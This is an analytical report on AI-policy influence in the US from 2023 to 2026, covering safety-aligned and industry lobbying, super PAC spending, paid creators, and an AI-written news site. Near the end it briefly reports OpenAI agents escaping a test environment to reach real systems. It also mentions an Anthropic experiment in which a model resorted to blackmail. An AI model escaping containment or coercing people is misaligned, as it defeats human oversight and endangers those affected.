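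The network had no common platform, but several members published proposals. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy program officer, released *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). The ideas included licenses for advanced models and large computing clusters, independent testing, incident reporting, clearer liability for developers and a way to shut down large clusters in an emergency. He wrote that these were his own opinions and that all needed more scrutiny. But he recommended grants in this field, so the list is a useful guide to what people at the funder hoped for.

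GovAI, a British nonprofit, made similar requests in its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. It wanted developers to report large training runs and computing companies to check the identity of their biggest customers. It also argued that spreading the benefits of AI did not require companies to open-source their most advanced models. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some of the newer think tanks wanted limits on advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China.

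| Policy sought in 2023 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licenses for advanced models | Congress has not enacted them; a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models |
| Reports on large training runs | Biden ordered them in 2023; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Independent testing | No federal requirement; developers may give the government early access |
| Incident reporting | California and New York require it; no general federal requirement |
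| Limits on open models | No federal limits |
| Tighter chip export controls | Biden tightened them; Trump allowed some sales to China |

### Licensing and the industry's response

Licensing looked most promising in September 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to issue the licenses, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). CSET linked the plan to its own work, noting that its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June that the country might need a new body to license AI software. But Sam Altman had also asked Congress for licensing, so the network deserves only part of the credit for putting it on the agenda.

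In 2024 Politico described a countercampaign led by IBM and Meta. Its other members included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI more as a business opportunity than as an existential danger, and argued that strict rules would help China. Lieu, who had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now said he would need to know what the threat was before legislating. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path." Senator Todd Young, whose office had a Horizon fellow in 2023, thought the government's existing steps were largely appropriate.

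Politico credited the industry's campaign with changing lawmakers' minds. That claim needs the same caution as claims about the network, because lawmakers may have changed their minds as they learned more about the technology. Congress also fails to pass most bills, whoever lobbies for them. Industry opposition and ordinary gridlock are together enough to explain why licensing failed. Whatever the cause, a network that dominated Washington should not have lost support so quickly for one of its main proposals.

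The proposed limits on open models fared worse. The 2023 order called only for a consultation on them, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting the models. IBM and Meta had campaigned for this outcome, but researchers and small companies that used open models also wanted it.

### The end of the executive order

The reporting rules were the network's clearest success, and they depended on who was president. Dean Ball, lead author of the plan that replaced the order, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the order had been unpopular in Silicon Valley. The 2024 election explains the order's revocation better than any change in public opinion or in AI.

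Ball's account also shows why access to the White House matters. When agencies sent conflicting comments on a draft, the person writing it decided between them. In 2023, RAND staff supplied text to the people doing the drafting. After January 2025, the drafters worked for an administration that saw AI regulation mainly as an obstacle.

Export controls support the accusation less than critics suggest. Muehlhauser left them off his list because the government had already adopted them in October 2022, and he saw both advantages and drawbacks. Ball had heard that White House staff strongly influenced the Biden administration's controls, so people such as Ben Buchanan may have influenced them. But rivalry with China gave both parties a reason to support the policy regardless of the network. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, against the wishes of many people in the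 network.

### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Cruz led the effort in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure from a budget bill. Safety groups had campaigned against the measure, but so had governors, state attorneys general, child-safety advocates and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. The near-unanimous vote suggests that the other opponents' concerns, and states' desire to keep their powers, mattered more than the network did.

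State legislatures were already passing AI laws, and Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count that rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. Most of these laws had little to do with the risk of human extinction. The network's role is easiest to see in California, where the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from the industry.

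A year later Newsom signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. These laws are successes for the network, because they address its main concern and groups close to it had worked for them. Public opinion also helped, as surveys consistently found more concern than optimism about AI. The difference between the two California bills also shows how much the supporters had to give up.

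### Federal action in 2026

By June 2026 the Trump administration had partly reversed its position. A new executive order invited developers to give the government access to powerful models for 30 days before release. In N2K CyberWire's *Changes to US AI policy landscape* (2026), the policy writer Ethan Cook attributed the shift to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities had alarmed cybersecurity officials. Mythos was a development in AI rather than a lobbying success, but the two aren't entirely separate, because Anthropic has ties to the network and some security experts dismissed the alarm as marketing. Cook doubted that it was marketing, partly because the Pentagon was using the model despite a ban.

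The order's terms suggest that the network was not in control. An earlier draft set a 90-day review period, which the industry rejected as too long. David Sacks, one of the network's leading critics, pushed for 30 days. Participation remained voluntary.

Congress also returned to stricter ideas. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

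Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. That power is close to what supporters of licensing wanted in 2023. But the bill would also override state AI laws, which could undo the network's gains in California and New York. There were dozens of other AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

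Obernolte moved from opposing licenses to proposing audits after two years of rapid progress in AI, which probably explains the change better than pressure from a network he had resisted. The network's earlier advocacy may still have mattered, because officials who suddenly want a rule often use an existing proposal, and the network had spent years writing them. The industry was preparing for the same opportunity. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

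### Why results cannot show coordination

The network's wins and losses are weak evidence of whether its members coordinated. Groups that never speak to one another can succeed if a president already agrees with them, and a disciplined alliance can lose to a richer opponent. The industry's 2024 campaign, which Politico called only "loosely coordinated," made more progress in Congress that year than the network did. The 2023 order therefore does not prove the critics' claim of coordination, nor does its revocation disprove it.

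A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security. Both had received Open Philanthropy money, the institute through its parent organization. The article does not specify whether the groups were exchanging drafts or planning a campaign together.

In his list, Muehlhauser wrote on April 17, 2023, that experts had begun drafting details for most of the ideas, which included licensing. Two days later, Jeff Alstott of RAND sent his detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network. Muehlhauser recommended several of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, and he may have known about Alstott's draft. If so, the funder and its grantee were sharing information about policy. But he also wrote that none of the ideas was originally his, and he could have been referring to other people's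 drafts. Correspondence between the two men from that spring might show whose drafts he meant.

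## Lobbying registers and election spending

Before late 2023, groups worried about catastrophic AI risk tried to influence Washington mainly through think tanks and congressional fellowships, which seldom appear in the federal lobbying register. In the last quarter of that year, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists, and each spent close to $100,000, as Bordelon reported. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to make developers liable for "severe harms," require permits for high-risk systems and let regulators pause AI projects in an emergency.

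### Two new lobbyists among hundreds

These were small sums by Washington's standards. By Lazzaro's figures, five big technology companies together spent an average of about $17 million a quarter on lobbying on all subjects in 2022, more than 80 times what the two groups spent together. Microsoft alone averaged about $2.4 million a quarter across 2023 and 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy, which conceded that it was hard to tell how much of that lobbying concerned AI.

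OpenAI is a closer comparison. It spent $380,000 on lobbying in 2023, about twice what the two safety groups spent in one quarter. OpenAI's spending nearly tripled to $1.13 million in 2024.

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 460 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190 percent from the year before, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The number had reached 462 in 2024 before that year's election. Most of the lobbyists wanted to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States should not copy European regulation.

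Spending has risen faster since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The latest total that includes trade associations is for the first quarter, when 11 technology companies and their associations spent $20 million, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

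Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic, which supports some regulation, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. A week before POGO published Steinhauser's remark, Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections.

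### Two election networks

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can campaign on issues, can give it money without naming its own donors. Each of the two main AI networks has a super PAC and a 501(c)(4).

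Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. They want light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centers in October 2026. The network copied the design of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in writer Molly White's spending tracker.

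Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Its Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy PAC, and its Republican arm is Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in early 2026. A later gift brought the total to $40 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

| Vehicle | What the public can see | What may stay hidden |
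|---|---|---|
| Lobbying report | The client and the amount | How much of the amount concerned AI |
| Leading the Future's four super PACs | Donors, and spending on each race | The donors behind any nonprofit that gives |
| Build American AI, its nonprofit | Whatever it chooses to announce | All its donors |
| Public First's three super PACs | Donors, and spending on each race | The donors behind Public First Action, their largest source of money |
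| Public First Action, its nonprofit | Anthropic's gifts, which the company disclosed | Its other donors |

Judged on their super PACs alone, Leading the Future is more transparent than Public First. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's lead committee raised by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), part of a tracker built on FEC filings. Public First's two party arms raised $29.2 million by the end of September. About $23.3 million of that, or 80 percent, came from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

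*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections, so the $23.3 million may not have come from Anthropic. If Public First Action kept to that condition, other donors paid for most of the network's campaigning, and the public does not know who they are. But the condition matters less than it seems to, because a large gift for issue campaigns frees a nonprofit's other money for elections.

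The donors named by Public First's super PACs include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and other Anthropic employees, who gave about $2.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Moskovitz is not among the large donors listed there, but most of the money came through the nonprofit, so it is impossible to tell from the filings whether he contributed.

OpenAI says that it has never funded the Leading the Future network and that Brockman gave in a personal capacity. Obsolete, a publication critical of the company, cites reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, joined early conversations about forming the group and helped set it up. Lehane said he was no longer involved in daily operations. Obsolete also reports that the head of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, which OpenAI contradicted. Build American AI's donor list would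 show whether OpenAI had given it money, but the law does not require the group to publish one.

The filings can also obscure where money goes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the Intercept's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

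### Money raised and money spent

The committees pass money to one another, so adding up what each one raised would count some dollars two or three times. The table separates those transfers from money spent for or against candidates. The figures for American Mission come from Citation Needed, and those for the other committees come from Transformer, including its *Think Big* (2026) and *Building the Future* (2026). The spending figures run to late November or December 1, while most fundraising figures stop in September or October.

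| Committee | Network | Raised | Of that, from its own network | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | $25.0 million | $24.5 million | $18.8 million |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | At least $20.3 million | At least $20 million | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | None reported | None reported | $2.5 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | $20.7 million | $19.5 million | $18.5 million |
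| Defending Our Values | Public First | $8.4 million | $8.2 million | $7.9 million |

Excluding transfers between super PACs, Leading the Future's network raised about $76 million and Public First's about $30 million. Citation Needed's higher total for Leading the Future, $80.8 million, probably counts a $5 million transfer to Think Big twice. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million on races, by Citation Needed's count, and Public First's two arms spent $26.4 million. The committees' next reports were due on December 3 and may change the fundraising totals.

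The groups announced much larger sums. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, but donors gave its lead committee only about $50 million that year. By April 2026 the announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference between the announced totals and the committee's receipts may consist of pledges and money held by nonprofits. Brockman withdrew one such pledge, a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, Curi reported.

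CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found the same gap in July. The two networks said they had raised more than $200 million, but had spent at least $44 million on candidates.

### What the money was for

The two networks spent more than a third of their combined total on one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Lasher's win did not clearly give Leading the Future an ally.

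Public First also supported at least one politician who did not share its backers' fears. It spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who in 2023 had dismissed existential risks as distractions. It may have valued her support for other AI rules or wanted an ally on the House Science Committee.

Leading the Future also sent voters inconsistent messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA," while another from the same network promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Naming the sponsor on such an ad meets the disclosure rules, but voters learn little from the name about why people with a financial stake in AI care about the seat.

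According to Gage, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. But Democrats did well across the country, and Hiscott and Hendrycks acknowledged in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, that AI's influence on the congressional results was unclear. The results are therefore poor evidence that either side's money was decisive.

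### Checking the November totals

Gage counted $27.9 million in spending by industry-aligned committees and $44.4 million by safety and populist ones up to November 6. The industry figure is almost certainly too low. Think Big and Building the Future together spent $21.3 million, which would leave $6.6 million for American Mission. Citation Needed's total for that committee is about $10 million higher. Late filings may explain the gap, but American Mission is unlikely to have spent another $10 million on candidates after election day.

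A separate total supports the correction. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, $170 million of it from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Gage's two figures add up to $72.3 million, but using $37.3 million for the industry side brings the sum to $81.7 million, which is much closer. White may have included a slightly different set of committees.

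The groups behind the $44.4 million can be classified in different ways. Public First's two arms account for $26.4 million, and other groups for about $18 million. Some of these were Public First's allies, such as You Can Push Back, which is supported by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Gage calls others AI populists and says they object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. These include Guardrails Alliance, which has received money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which is run by Democratic campaign veterans. Curi, however, calls Guardrails Alliance a safety group.

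It is reasonable to include the populists in a count of support for regulation, but not to treat all $44.4 million as spending by the network that Politico described in 2023. A teachers' union, for example, can oppose AI companies without any connection to Moskovitz or effective altruism. There are some peripheral links, though. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving to candidates because he feared Leading the Future would silence them.

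The industry total is incomplete too. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, according to Gage. Federal counts also leave out Meta's committees for state races, which had spent $1.9 million, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker. Adding both amounts would still leave the industry total below $44.4 million.

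Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) rejects the division into two sides and counts Anthropic's gifts together with those of OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz, for a total of more than $180 million in industry money. This total is a fair measure of how much AI companies and their investors gave to politics, but a poor measure of support for any policy, because the two networks spent millions against each other.

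### Who outspends whom

Safety advocates often say the industry outspends them, while their critics point to the safety side's large totals in 2026, and both can cite accurate figures.

| Measure | Industry side | Safety side | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying in the last quarter of 2023 | About $2.4 million (Microsoft's average, all subjects) | About $0.2 million (two groups) | Industry |
| Election spending to April 2026 | $8.2 million | $3.6 million | Industry |
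| Election spending to July 2026, main networks | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | Industry |
| Election spending to late November 2026, main networks | $37.3 million | $26.4 million | Industry |
| Same, with safety allies and populists | $37.3 million | $44.4 million | Safety and populists |
| Raised for the 2026 elections, main networks | About $76 million | About $30 million | Industry |

The April figures come from an early version of Transformer's tracker and the July figures from Citation Needed's *Networks*.

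The industry has outspent the safety side on lobbying throughout. This would be true even if Anthropic were counted on the safety side, because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together spent almost four times as much as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Leading the Future has outspent Public First on elections overall, though not in the Bores race. The safety side leads only late in 2026, and only when its total includes allies and populists.

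These comparisons leave out the kinds of influence that first drew attention to the network. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $30 million in 2023 alone, more than Microsoft spent on lobbying in 2023 and 2024 combined. Not all of that money was for AI, and most of the research it funded was not lobbying in the ordinary sense. Still, lobbying reports alone would have made the network seem almost absent from Washington in 2023. Companies also pay for research and congressional fellows, so a complete comparison would include this spending on both sides.

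Informal contacts are even harder to count. The public learned from a leaked email, not a lobbying report, that Jeff Alstott had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staffers. Even registered lobbyists may do their most useful work without asking lawmakers for anything. Varun Krovi, who handled government relations for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, told the Associated Press that offering to answer lawmakers' technical questions was "incredibly powerful" because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill." The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said this kind of teaching was the main thing it did.

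## Public campaigns and undisclosed sponsors

Lobbying reports and election filings cover little of the money that groups spend to change public opinion about AI. In a November 2025 post on X, David Sacks claimed that Americans distrusted AI because a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid for propaganda. If he was right, the polls that safety groups cite in favor of regulation partly reflect their own donors' spending.

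### Did public concern need a sponsor?

Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Roytburg reported that Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Sam Bankman-Fried, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. But her total covers research as well as publicity. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor, has paid for technical research at AI companies. The amount spent on persuading the public must therefore be smaller than the total, perhaps much smaller.

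Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides donations to AI safety groups, including how freely newspapers can criticize a technology that the government promotes. A better test of the campaigns' effect would compare American opinion before and after them, or compare people who saw more of them with people who saw less.

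Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and also wanted AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein objected more specifically that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that concern the billionaires.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Seismic has a reason to say that the public needs more persuading, but its finding fits the survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe. If a campaign about extinction had created the distrust, extinction should rank higher.

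The donors had also spent most of their money on persuading elite institutions, putting in hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade. The Post described the turn to social media as a recent change of strategy. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good, up from 44 percent a year earlier, according to *The Influence Machine*, a Substack essay critical of the industry's political spending. The campaigns may have contributed to the 11-point rise, but the 44 percent was recorded before much of the social media push.

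Some of the public anger about AI has gone further than the safety movement wanted. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, people outside the movement celebrated the attack, while PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, condemned it. The movement has some connection to the case, because a Substack account in the suspect's name had discussed a well-known book on AI and extinction. But its organizations do not control everyone who is angry about AI.

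### Humans First

Critics' main example of astroturf is Humans First. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. It presented itself as a "nonpartisan social movement" for "everyday people," and its founders did not publicize their jobs at the center. The Dossier found that almost everyone on its early Instagram account worked for an organization aligned with effective altruism.

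In March 2026 the group gathered dozens of people from the left and right in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organize the January 6, 2021, rally. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. That is close to the licensing that members of the network wanted in 2023.

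The Dossier emphasized that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The last of that money came in the exit grant of October 2023, so Kremer was roughly right when she told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years. She added that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz, but she did not identify its donors.

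It is less clear who decided the message. Kremer said she became involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and that the bipartisan version failed because the left and right "operate in completely different ways." The Dossier allowed that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck might sincerely distrust AI, but accused the organizers of having "harvested" such views by selecting people who already held them. Citing The Verge, it also described how Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute invited Joe Allen, a Bannon associate and co-founder of Humans First, to a private meeting in Manhattan. Allen then attended a conference in New Orleans, where about 90 political and civic leaders met to produce a declaration on AI. That was joint planning, but the declaration was public and carried its signers' names.

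"Astroturf" describes the first version of Humans First fairly well, because professional staff presented their project as a movement of ordinary people without mentioning their employer. To apply the word to Kremer's version, critics would need evidence that the center or its donors still paid for the group or approved its letter.

By November 2026, The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, was senior policy advisor to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks that does not name its donors, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) had extended the accusation to conservative opponents of data centers more generally.

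### Paid creators on both sides

Safety groups pay people with large audiences because their own are small. The YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and the first months of 2026, the Post reported. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of Hank Green's program SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

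The two ControlAI videos could not have moved national opinion much. An 11-point change in the Quinnipiac poll represents about 30 million American adults. Even if every view had come from a different American adult and changed that person's mind, the videos would account for only about a ninth of the change. Other creators reached more people. Drew Spartz told an audience in Berkeley that his video about an Anthropic experiment got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder," a detail he had found in the company's paper.

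The sponsors seem to have controlled the creators' subject more than their opinions. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for creators, required that 60 percent of their content during the program be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly posts about jobs. Green told the Post that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us," and pointed to his unpaid interviews with people who held other views. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, spoke openly about the strategy and defended it as a way to close an "awareness gap." Still, viewers need to see the sponsor's name in the video itself, because they may not have read a newspaper interview about it.

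The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described a much more controlling offer in a September 2026 video. She said that a lobbying organization, which would not reveal who was funding it, had offered her a high fee to say that AI would kill everyone. It supplied a script and specified which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. This account comes from *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. If Hossenfelder's description is accurate, a hidden sponsor was trying to buy an opinion, but nobody has connected the offer to Moskovitz or to any named safety group.

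The same article describes an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, in which a mother talked about her child's suicide. A public relations firm, People First, used a public web page to recruit construction workers, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos for a campaign called Protect What's Human. But someone who sees only the finished video may mistake it for a neighbor's spontaneous opinion unless it includes a disclosure.

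The best-documented case of paying influencers for scripted content is on the industry's side. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, provided the brief and sample scripts, one of which ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with left-of-center audiences, who might have been suspicious of a message from the group's backers, and its offer did not disclose the funding. When WIRED asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied. Because the price, the author of the scripts and the intended audience are known, this case is stronger evidence of a concealed sponsor than anything on record about ControlAI or the Frame Fellowship.

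### Subsidized reporters and automated ones

Critics make a similar complaint about the Tarbell Center, which supports fellowships for journalists who cover AI. In September 2026 Crozier included its fellows in his accusation that Anthropic's allies were behind supposedly independent warnings. A few days later Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described subsidized journalism as part of a self-reinforcing system. In its account, AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups interpret the alarming results, journalists with philanthropic support write about them, and public fear increases demand for more testers and regulators.

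Such a system can work without anyone planning it, since each participant could believe in the work and respond only to the step before. A journalism fellowship may also affect coverage as a Horizon fellow affects a Senate office, by making it cheaper to cover one subject, even if the donor never sees a story in advance. Articles should disclose when a donor helps pay the reporter, but the payment does not show who decided what the article would say. To show that the center or a donor did, critics would need messages in which one of them asked for a story or a change to one. Comparing fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would show whether the money affected coverage more subtly.

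The Wire by Acutus, a site that started in December 2025, published 94 articles in less than four months without naming a reporter, editor or owner. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) used detection software that classified 69 percent of the articles as entirely written by AI and another 28 percent as partly written by AI. The site's publicly visible code included a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer." The site published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

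Johnston began investigating after Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, received loaded questions from a reporter called "Michael Chen," who was almost certainly a program. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reported a similar email from February. A Harvard professor who had answered questions from Acutus described it on LinkedIn as the work of "independent journalists." Acutus had therefore misled both its interviewees and its readers about who was asking the questions.

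It is harder to show who paid for Acutus. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus articles favored several of the firm's clients, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection. This is good circumstantial evidence that Novus was involved. Novus also listed as a client Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. The evidence linking Acutus to Leading the Future consists of that client list and similar arguments, with no record of a payment or instruction. Only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI, and the rest covered topics such as drug pricing and Senate races, so the site may have served many clients or none in particular.

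The accusation became stronger as people repeated it, as the one against Open Philanthropy had. Johnston wrote in his article that OpenAI's super PAC "may be using" the site, but in his headline that the super PAC appeared to be funding it. PauseAI then wrote that the site's ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI itself. Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from Acutus, which stopped publishing, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The site deceived a few interviewees, but almost nobody read it, so it can hardly have changed public opinion.

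Johnston has a stake in the dispute too. He is executive director of The Midas Project, which Tom's Hardware describes as an AI safety nonprofit. The Midas Project runs Model Republic, which published his article. He also wrote that an anonymous account tied to the same political operation had been attacking him. A reader who admired the article complained in a comment that Model Republic's About page did not name an author, and asked where the funding came from. But readers can check much of his evidence about Acutus themselves, because it came from public code.

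### The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in posts that had 173 million views by late September. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. Each side then accused the other of organizing the reaction.

Wang argued in the Stanford Review that effective altruists had used Coxon and two earlier events to build support for a slowdown. On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to real systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On July 28, by Wang's count, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing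 the Frontier*, an open letter about slowing the automation of AI research.

The incident alone could explain why the bills and the letter followed so quickly. Two days is a short time to write a bill, so Lieu's office may already have had a draft. If so, it would be useful to know who helped with it. Wang pointed out that Anthropic ranked second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. Such rankings combine donations from a company's employees and its political committee. Neither man looked like a dependable ally, since Lieu had been noncommittal when the Future of Life Institute lobbied him in 2023 and Obernolte had opposed licensing.

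An open letter from employees of rival companies requires coordination, and this one named two nonprofits that had helped organize it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Wang traced Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism through their careers and donations. Hedley spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview once received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley held that post. Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and had donated to a super PAC that supports AI safety rules. These facts make it likely that the organizers shared some views and acquaintances, but they do not connect the letter to Lieu's bill or to Coxon's decision six weeks later.

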